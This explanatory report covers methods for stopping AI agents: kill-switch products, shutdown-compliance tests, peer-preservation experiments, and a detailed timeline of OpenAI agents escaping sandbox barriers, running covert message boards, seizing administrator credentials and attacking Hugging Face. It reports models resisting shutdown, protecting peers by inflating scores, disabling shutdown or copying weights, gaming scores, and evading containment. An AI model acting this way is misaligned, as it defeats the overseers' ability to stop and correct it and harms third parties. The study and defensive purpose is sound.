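MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works at a model proxy, a program that forwards agents' requests to a model. The product's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes two policies that customers apply to each proxy. One flags suspicious behaviour, and the other quarantines an agent by blocking its access to the proxy. A person reviews the flags, decides whether to quarantine the agent, and can later restore its access.

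The switch identifies an agent by a name in its token and blocks only exact matches. Customers have to register each agent, and the switch works only on gateways they run themselves. An agent could therefore escape by calling the model directly, using a different identity or going through a proxy without the policy. If several agents share an identity, blocking it stops them all.

MuleSoft claimed when it announced the switch that it instantly revokes an agent's tokens, and that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. When the product became generally available, MuleSoft said that it blocks an agent at every model proxy simultaneously. According to the manual, the block works only at proxies where the customer has applied the policy, so a customer should test the broader marketing claims before relying on them.

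The company also promises to restore an agent to its exact earlier state without manual data repair. That may be possible for the agent's access and settings, but it isn't possible in general for what happened outside the agent, such as a payment that went through during the stop.

Okta uses the term for a manual procedure in which an administrator must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. According to Okta, the agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately.

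MintMCP, which sells a gateway between agents and tools, has a single shutoff switch for a whole organisation. MintMCP's *Operational controls* states that using the switch makes every tool call through the gateway fail, including calls from existing sessions and from human users. The switch does not stop agents from reaching tools by another route.

At the business software company ServiceNow, a "kill switch" is mainly a way to control costs. By default, ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* only sends warnings. If the customer turns on enforcement, it disables the rule that starts an agent. It does this after three consecutive days on which the rule fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records, so the agent starts at least 375 times before the switch acts. This is useful for limiting a slow waste of money, but much too slow to stop an agent that is deleting data.

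A buyer needs to ask which layer a product cuts off, who triggers the cutoff, and what happens to existing tokens and tasks. The buyer would learn more about these points from a drill with a deliberately unregistered agent than from a vendor's demonstration.

### The case against relying on one master switch

A shared stop switch can work better than hundreds of separate ones, but if it fails, it can fail for every agent. The switch may also depend on something the operator has cut off. For example, if staff sign in to it through the company's identity service, disabling that service could lock them out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends that stop mechanisms and logs use identities and infrastructure that the agents can't access. Otherwise, an agent with stolen administrator credentials could disable the switch, or restore its own access after being cut off.

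People can misuse the switch too. An attacker who steals one administrator's password could shut down the whole business, and a rival manager could stop a project for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring two people to approve a stop reduces this risk, but if the second person takes ten minutes to answer, the 200 agents make another 2,000 price changes. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop a single group of agents and to require a second person for a company-wide stop or a restart.

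The most common drawback of cutting off access is probably that it also stops work that had nothing wrong with it. A hospital might use one model account to draft appointment letters and to flag urgent test results. Closing the account over a fault in the letters would also delay the test results. The hospital needs separate accounts, or staff who can take over the flagging immediately.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives similar warnings about disabling agent identities across a whole organisation. Some features may fail without any obvious error, and teams may start building agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents. Some older agents already have such identities, so a ban on agent identities doesn't stop them. Microsoft recommends first running its blocking policies in a mode that reports what they would block without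 blocking it, which is useful for preparation but not in an emergency.

Operators are likely to hesitate longer before using a switch that disrupts more. MuleSoft argues that a narrow, reversible stop makes it reasonable to act on a suspicion, which is a good reason to have smaller switches as well as a large one. The company could first close the price agents' model account, then have the database reject their tokens. Only the second step would affect the 20 agents in the office.

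## Test whether agents obey a stop and whether they protect one another

An operator can end an agent's process or cut off its access without its cooperation, but a request to stop works only if the agent complies. A drill that tests everything at once makes failures hard to interpret. Suppose five of 100 agents keep running after a stop order. If the order never reached them, sending it again should help. If they received it and carried on, they may well ignore a second one.

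The q in the earlier calculations, the chance that one stop works, is therefore the chance that the order arrives multiplied by the chance that the model obeys it. If 99% of orders arrive and the model obeys 95% of those, q is about 94%. An operator can measure delivery by sending stop orders to simple programs that always obey, and can measure obedience by putting the order directly in the model's input.

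### Turning recorded work into a shutdown test

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured obedience separately. They start with a recording of an agent at work, which contains its instructions, the model's messages and the results its tools returned. They cut the recording off at a random point, add a request to stop, and give it to a model, which replies as if it were the agent in the middle of the job. The test software blocks any further work on the task. Almost any recording, including one of somebody's real work, can be made into a shutdown test this way.

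The request takes one of six forms:

- a plain order to stop now;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a notice that a production system is down and needs the computing resources;
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler;
- a notice that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget and must stop.

The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Its instructions identify the operator's key in advance, so the check can establish that the request is genuine. The check matters because a model that ignores an unsigned stop request may be behaving sensibly, since the text could have come from anyone able to edit a file the agent reads.

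Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: bug fixes in real software (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and developers' recorded sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). They planned 63,000 tests, using six requests and ten cut-off points for each recording. They counted a reply as non-compliant if it postponed or refused the stop or tried to continue the task. They put replies that did neither, such as empty ones, in a separate category.

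| Model | Non-compliant, bug fixes | Non-compliant, command line | Non-compliant, developer sessions | Stopped, command line, with signature check | Stopped, command line, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% | 70.9% |
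| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% | 77.0% |

The share of agents that stopped is more useful to an operator than the share that disobeyed. When Fable 5 had the signature check on the command-line tasks, it never disobeyed, but in about 6% of its replies it neither stopped nor continued the work, and an operator can't count those replies as stops.

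The stopping rates are also a fairer measure of the signature check's effect than the non-compliance rates *ShutdownMod* compares, because the paper counts replies with no decision as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. On the command-line tasks, six of the seven models stopped more often with the check. DeepSeek stopped less often, possibly because the more complicated reply format gave it more ways to make a mistake.

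Even the best of these rates is too low for a large group. If 100 agents each stopped as reliably as GPT-5.6-Sol did on the command-line tasks, independently of each other, the chance that all of them would stop is slightly under 75%.

### Why some models carried on

A second model labelled the reason given in each non-compliant reply. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%). Most of these replies came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check when it gave this reason. In the developer sessions, 26% of the replies put the task first, and another 19% agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. On the bug fixes, 52% gave no reason. These labels describe what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

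Non-compliance also varied with the wording of the request. It was lowest in all three collections, at 1.1% or less, when the request said the task had been cancelled. A budget warning sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi K3 replied to one, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The six requests differ in several ways, so the results don't prove that cancellation notices work best, but an operator could reasonably say in a stop order that nobody will use the unfinished work.

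In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the software had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Those replies made up less than 1% of all replies in that collection.

When agents disobeyed on the other two collections, they usually didn't signal it. Only 17% of non-compliant replies on bug fixes, and 29% on command-line tasks, used the commands for postponing or refusing. In most of the rest, the agent continued the task, which an operator who watches only for refusals will miss.

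Agents that are suspicious of stop requests are harder to stop, but they are also harder to trick into stopping. In runs without signatures, Biyani and colleagues planted the emergency halt in data that the agents read during their tasks, so that stopping was the wrong response. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. This result fits the experiments by Peigné and colleagues, which suggested that defences against hostile messages might make agents harder to stop. But the signature check largely solved this problem for Fable 5, which almost never obeyed planted requests and obeyed genuine ones far more often when it could check them.

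Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from a test, but didn't measure whether the tested models recognised it themselves. The average estimate was 0.95 for bug fixes, 0.975 for command-line tasks and 0.79 for developer sessions. Real transcripts from everyday use scored 0.81, so the developer sessions looked no more artificial than real work, even with the stop request included.

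All the tasks were software work. Each test measured only how the model responded to a request that had already arrived, so a model that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. None of the tests involved a group of agents working together the way OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The earlier maths test

The best-known earlier result comes from experiments in 2025, in which Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether such evidence supports fears of catastrophe.

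An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that after the first clarification the problem was largely limited to one model.

The newer GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 nearly always stopped in *ShutdownMod*, but the tests differ too much to show how much of this is improvement. Not all newer models stop reliably. In a smaller test with a plain, unsigned stop order, Biyani and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 22 of 50 bug fixes, while Anthropic's Opus 5 stopped on all 50.

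### Protecting another model

A supervising agent may have to shut down another agent, or grade its work knowing that a low grade will lead to shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested such situations in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026). Kahn (2026) describes the experiments in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

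The scenarios took place at a fictional company called OpenBrain. One model, the critic, either graded the work of another model, the peer, or managed the files that held the peer's weights. If the critic did its job faithfully, the peer would be shut down. No instruction asked the critic to prevent this. The critic learned about its history with the peer from documents it read during the task.

The researchers counted four kinds of behaviour as protection: inflating a peer's scores, disabling its shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere, and complying only when people seemed to be watching. All seven models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1) protected peers to some degree.

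The highest rates of protecting peers came from Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use to build agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

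The history between the models made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in only about 15% of cases when the other model was not a partner, according to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report. All seven models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative. Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one.

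Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team had not yet tested whether models would protect human employees from dismissal in the same way. Without that test, it is hard to tell loyalty to other AI models from a general reluctance to do harm.

### What the results mean

If models wanted to survive, the threat of permanent deletion should make them harder to stop. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a version of the maths test. Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and 84% when told in advance to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. (The 7% figure counts even a brief look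 around before complying as a failure, so it isn't comparable with Palisade's rates.)

These results fit persistence on the task and unclear instructions much better than a wish to survive. Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the maths problems, when it had no task left to continue.

Some evidence supports the survival reading. A commenter on the DeepMind post cites an Anthropic experiment in which most models threatened a manager with blackmail to avoid replacement, even without an explicit goal. But according to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that such behaviour almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Fiora Starlight says in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026) that older Claude models express strong aversion to their retirement and newer ones much less. However,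 a model's statements about being retired are weak evidence of how it will respond to a stop order.

Other commenters argue that the distinction matters less than it seems. An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist a stop, because almost any task is easier to finish while running. Clearer instructions can fix a known case but may not help in an unanticipated one. In some *ShutdownMod* replies, models continued after a successful signature check, which supports part of this argument. Those models had confirmed that the operator wanted them to stop, so doubt about who sent the order can't explain why they continued.

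The models may also have treated the tests as games. In the original version of the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs. With the advance warning, there were far fewer non-compliant runs, but that share rose to 89%. Qwen, however, still had a 6.1% non-compliance rate in the developer sessions, which looked like ordinary work.

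Persistence on the task can't explain the peer-preservation results, because the critic could finish its task only by letting the peer be shut down. The large effect of a shared history is consistent with role-play, since a model trained on human stories may continue a story about loyal partners. Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections look more like the result of safety training against causing harm, applied too broadly. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Yujin Potter, the study's lead author, as saying that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect peers.

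### When one model supervises another

A supervisor that hesitates to shut down its workers is a problem, whatever the reason, because even a forced stop depends on a model's compliance if another agent has to give the command. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports on a study from Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents had to supervise a partner and shut it down if necessary. They tried to prevent the partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. The article relies on the German newspaper Bild, so the figure needs to be checked against the study.

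AI judges are often lenient, so an inflated grade doesn't always mean that a judge is protecting another agent. *OSReward* (2026) found that models grading computer-use agents accepted failed work about three times as often as they rejected successful work, with no shutdown involved. In *Context Over Content* (2026), judges detected fewer unsafe answers when told that a low score would lead to retraining or decommissioning. But they also became more lenient when told that the result would decide whether a model was deployed, which suggests that they respond to high stakes in general.

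If the worker and supervisor are copies of one model, they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a worker dismisses 10% of genuine stop orders as fake, and a supervisor is supposed to catch these errors. If the supervisor makes the same error equally often but independently, both fail in 1% of cases. If it is a copy of the worker reading the same text, both may fail in nearly 10%. Using a different model as supervisor might reduce these shared mistakes, but it could still protect the worker, since the critics in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study were judging other models.

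*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) recommends separating the agents' roles, hiding which model produced the work, and keeping the monitoring independent. Hiding the worker's identity and history makes sense because history strongly affected Gemini 3 Flash, but it probably won't be enough, since the rate for non-partners was still 15%.

An operator can also measure the bias. The supervisor could grade 100 reports with known faults, first with no mention of consequences and then, in a fresh session, with a note that a failing grade will shut the worker down. If it catches 90 faults the first time and 70 the second, it is too lenient to decide on shutdowns. It can still flag problems, but a person or an ordinary program should make the decision and carry it out. For example, a program could end any worker that is still making tool calls 60 seconds after a stop order, without consulting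 a model.

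## A real case: stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop a group of agents that it had meant to work alone. It had started tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software through a given weakness. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared server, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) made these estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and transcripts.

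The agents got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

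OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes several points at which staff could have stopped the agents or tried to. All times below are in UTC.

### A server repair that left the agents alone

The shared server held software packages so agents could install programs without going online. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

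On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The run continued until the agents' heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. It started empty, without the old messages, and new jobs no longer came with the credential that agents had shared.

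OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had found it on 27 June.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI executives, reported that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. The repair appears less deliberate in the later technical report, where the server failed first and responders found the compromise while restoring it. Fortune also dated the hack to 9 July, while OpenAI now dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The earlier date may refer to the agents' preparations.

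### The message board returns

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first message on the new board appeared at 16:01 on 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The agents needed much less time than that to begin posting, because the earliest-started user of the board that Wijk and colleagues could trace had started at about 21:00 on 7 July, only 19 hours before the message.

Wijk and colleagues date the main board a little later, to about 23:00 on 8 July. The agent that started it had found out about seven hours earlier that it could leave entries on the server, but only later thought of using them to ask for help. By then, other agents had been using a smaller board elsewhere on the same server for about five hours, which the main board's founder did not know. Erasing one board offered little protection because different agents could have the same idea independently.

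Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. OpenAI also supplied new recruits by launching more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The earlier regrowth calculation counted only agents that survivors restart, but here a group could also grow when agents that were already running joined it.

Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working in groups. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board was in use, and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. This probably made the agents more likely to come up with the same idea during the tests. The model retained what it had learned after the rebuild erased the messages.

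*What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a critical commentary, calls it "utterly insane" to have let the models keep training after the rebuild. A pause might have kept the habit from getting stronger, but it wouldn't have removed what the model had already learned in May and June. For that, OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model from the tests or retrain it. It would also have had to deal with the impossible tasks, which gave the next set of agents the same reason to look for help.

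### A handover and a coordinator

The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, meaning the test allowed it to work longer. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name.

PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer, PHASEONE[big], could take over its research. It compressed its notes into a file, split the file across several messages and posted them on the board. PHASEONE[big] read them and continued the research without repeating finished work. After that, the group would have lost very little if PHASEONE10841 had been shut down.

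PHASEONE[big] then began dividing the work among other agents. It sent them hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. These figures are uncertain because they depend on automatic sorting of the messages. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments, so PHASEONE[big]'s influence went beyond its own messages. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

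In terms of the five patterns, this was a group of peers with a shared store, in which some agents had become orchestrators for part of the work. Ending PHASEONE[big] would have removed an important coordinator, but other agents made about 90% of the assignments.

Agents also sometimes covered for each other. In one team, agent B was responsible for a file on the server. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy and announced that it would upload it after a countdown. Nobody objected, and D uploaded the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over. Other attempts at coordination were less orderly. One agent gave the rest of the board only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

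An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so several agents left scripts behind to post information about the scoring program to the board afterwards. Wijk and colleagues identified 351 messages connected with these scripts. Agents also risked their own tasks in experiments for the group, and some crashed or ended their own runs as a result. This behavior is hard to explain by a wish to survive and fits better with persistence on a shared project.

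### Losing the coordinators on 12 July

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity related to Hugging Face then fell considerably.

This was something like a natural experiment in removing the hubs of a network. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the agents did not end because responders had chosen them. But several things make the result hard to interpret:

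- **The cause is an inference.** Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed the agents, because they came from two batches with different start times and had not discussed a common deadline. They did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.
- **The attack had produced little of use.** Agents had hoped for clues about the scoring and had found few, so some might have moved on anyway. PHASEONE[big] appeared to lose interest after the agents it had assigned found no link between Hugging Face and their targets.
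- **Many ordinary agents ended too.** The fall in activity may come from the loss of so many workers as much as from the loss of coordination.
- **A model chose the eleven coordinators.** GPT-5.6 Sol picked them out from the messages and transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its analysis was often unreliable.

The attack also continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and copied its private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass ending. By 13 July, an agent called CDA23 was coordinating a renewed attack on OpenAI's own server and probably what remained of the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether CDA23 took over from the lost coordinators or would have become prominent anyway.

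This fits the earlier network calculations, in which losing the hubs ends coordination but doesn't stop agents that still have access.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to close a customer's environment that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face didn't need the agents' cooperation or OpenAI's help to do this. One agent reported on the board that its access had stopped working. Another took the error for a temporary overload and decided to wait for the service to recover. Cutting off access protected Hugging Face, but agents were still running at OpenAI, ready to continue if their access came back.

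### From the alert to the last checkpoint

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible.

On 13 July, agents in the first group had copied a key that let them create administrator credentials. The key and the code for using it were still on OpenAI's server after the mass shutdown and Hugging Face's lockout. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, which used a different internal model, found them and used them to become administrators. Deleting the earlier accounts would not have kept these agents out, because they could create new credentials at any time. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later wave of agents rediscovered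 the message board and copied the first group's method of signing messages.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, taken control of one of the underlying machines and created another administrator account. That account existed for about eight hours before responders deleted it.

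In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods agents had created, disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. That day they also found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which connected the two investigations.

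OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from starting and, at first, denied its research containers all outgoing network access. It cut the containers' connection to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

Stopping the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the family of research models, and OpenAI locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. Responders then found that another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family was still in use, though it had handled little traffic. They shut it down on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that every job was shut down and ten days after the alert.

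The table compares each step with the four tests of a completed stop.

| Step | Nothing is running | No permission remains usable | No trigger is waiting | Nothing will restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff let the run continue | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 5–6 July: OpenAI rebuilds the server | Not met; requests to reach the internet continued on 6 July | Partly met; agents could still use the server without the old shared credential | Not met; tests resumed on 7 July | Not met; the same model received the same kinds of task |
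| 12 July: many agents end | Not met; the others continued the attack | Not met; stolen credentials still worked | Not met; ExploitGym could start new runs | Not met; the board and its files remained |
| 13 July: Hugging Face cuts access | Not met; some agents waited for access to return | Met for the access Hugging Face had found, but not at OpenAI | Not met; ExploitGym could start new runs | Not met; later agents reused leftover keys and code |
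| 19–20 July: OpenAI stops ExploitGym | Met for ExploitGym, but not for other jobs using the models | Partly met; OpenAI removed accounts and cut connections | Met for ExploitGym | Partly met; the models were still available |
| 23–29 July: OpenAI withdraws the models | Met as far as OpenAI knows | Uncertain; other organisations had to cancel some of the credentials | Met for ExploitGym | Probably met; OpenAI locked the weights and removed the copies it had found |

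OpenAI could not meet the second test by itself, because the agents had collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face, its users and other services, and only the issuers could cancel them. The containment figures come from OpenAI alone, since Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

### How much was due to late detection

All the damage at Hugging Face happened before OpenAI began its main effort to stop the agents. The new board had existed for 11 days by then, and the alert that staff had decided not to act on was 22 days old.

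If OpenAI had noticed the board as soon as it appeared on 8 July, and had again taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, it would have begun at about 21:35 that evening. The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems more than two days later, at 04:38 on 11 July. Even a slow stop would therefore have been early enough, provided that it covered the ExploitGym runs and prevented new ones from starting.

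OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is judging its own new system, with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert, had traced it to the right test and knew about the message board. The delay after that came from misjudging how serious the activity was, and OpenAI has since revised its rules for such decisions.

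Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July, so OpenAI would also have had to keep those runs from starting or give them a different model.

The number of agents and their shared store explain other parts of the incident. One agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours, and the notes remained after the agents that wrote them had ended. The attack continued after its main coordinators had ended, and later agents reused what the first group had left behind. OpenAI also missed a little-used version of the model for six days. A single agent could also have left files on a server, but it couldn't have handed its work to a successor with a larger budget while hundreds of others searched for a way in.

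The agents were still much easier to stop than 1,200 independent programs, because they all ran on OpenAI's computers, nearly all used one model, and OpenAI could block the test that started them. This supports the objection that many distributed systems depend on a few things that someone can switch off. However, the controls were not quick to use in July, and OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. Responders ended runs rather than asking agents to stop, so the incident provides no evidence about whether these agents would have obeyed.

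The account may still change. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other incidents and that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe it had found. California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims.

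The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. One agent allegedly escaped its isolation during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, the delay was not due to late detection or a large number of agents.

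## Stop agents on machines the operator does not control

OpenAI could eventually stop its agents because it controlled both the computers and the model. When agents run a downloaded model on other people's machines, the operator controls neither. Those machines may be rented under a false name, stolen, or lent by volunteers.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody has a complete list of the machines running it, because anyone can copy the file without telling the developer. The machines have no common owner and may be in a dozen countries, so each court or police force can act on only some of them. The developer can't recall the model either, because taking the file off a download site prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't stop existing copies from working.

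The first step is to find out where the model runs. An agent's software may run on a hijacked computer abroad but call a hosted model with a stolen key. The model company can then cut off the agent's access by cancelling the key. This works unless the model's weights are also on machines the operator doesn't control.

### Many owners, or none

The most common case is lawful use by companies and hobbyists, who already run agents built on downloaded models on their own machines, for their own purposes. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same downloaded bookkeeping agent, and its developer discovers that a certain kind of invoice makes it pay strangers. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version. If the warning reaches 90% of the businesses and 90% of those act on it, 1,900 businesses will still be running the faulty agent. Much like a product recall, this process is slow and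 incomplete, but most owners want it to succeed.

Other networks have no owner by design. Some use a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no single participant can change it. A program stored on the ledger can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, even after its author has disappeared. A large language model can't practically run there, because every participating computer would have to repeat its calculations. An agent that keeps its money and rules on the ledger therefore still needs its model to run on ordinary machines, whose owners can switch them off.

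Volunteers can share even the work of running a large model. In *Petals* (2022), Borzunov and colleagues split BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, across consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. The model produced about one token per second. The network had no central machine to shut down, but it needed enough volunteers to leave their computers on.

Participants can also overrule a supposedly unchangeable ledger if enough of them agree. In 2016, an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars from the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Most participants adopted new software that moved the money back. A minority refused and kept running the original ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. An order to stop an ownerless group of agents could split the network in the same way and leave the agents running on one side. Developers have built the parts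 of such a system, but a capable agent that pays for its own hosting and nobody can switch off is still mostly hypothetical.

The third case is agents that spread without permission. Both OpenAI's agents and Claude models have broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models did this to three organisations during security tests. But the developers could still turn off the models these agents were using. As far as is publicly known, agents have copied themselves from machine to machine, including their weights, only in laboratory tests.

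### Two botnet takedowns

Police and security companies have decades of experience with a similar problem: botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column, describes an operation in March 2026 in which the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets with more than three million devices in total. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The people running the botnets rented them to other criminals, who used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

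Emotet was a centralised botnet that spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers. According to the US Justice Department, it infected more than 1.6 million machines between April 2020 and January 2021. The operators controlled these machines through several hundred servers around the world.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of those servers in an operation that Europol and Eurojust coordinated. They redirected infected computers to police servers and sent an update through Emotet's own update system. On 25 April, the update removed Emotet from the machines that had received it.

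Emotet stayed down for about ten months after the takedown. In November 2021, TrickBot, a separate botnet that the police cleanup had not covered, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had survived an attempted takedown in 2020. In 2022, Emotet was again sending large amounts of malicious email.

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking details and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The FBI estimated that the botnet infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. Each computer kept a list of others and passed orders on to them, so the police couldn't stop the network by seizing a central server. If a computer lost contact with its peers, it tried a new list of 1,000 web domains each week until it found one the criminals had registered.

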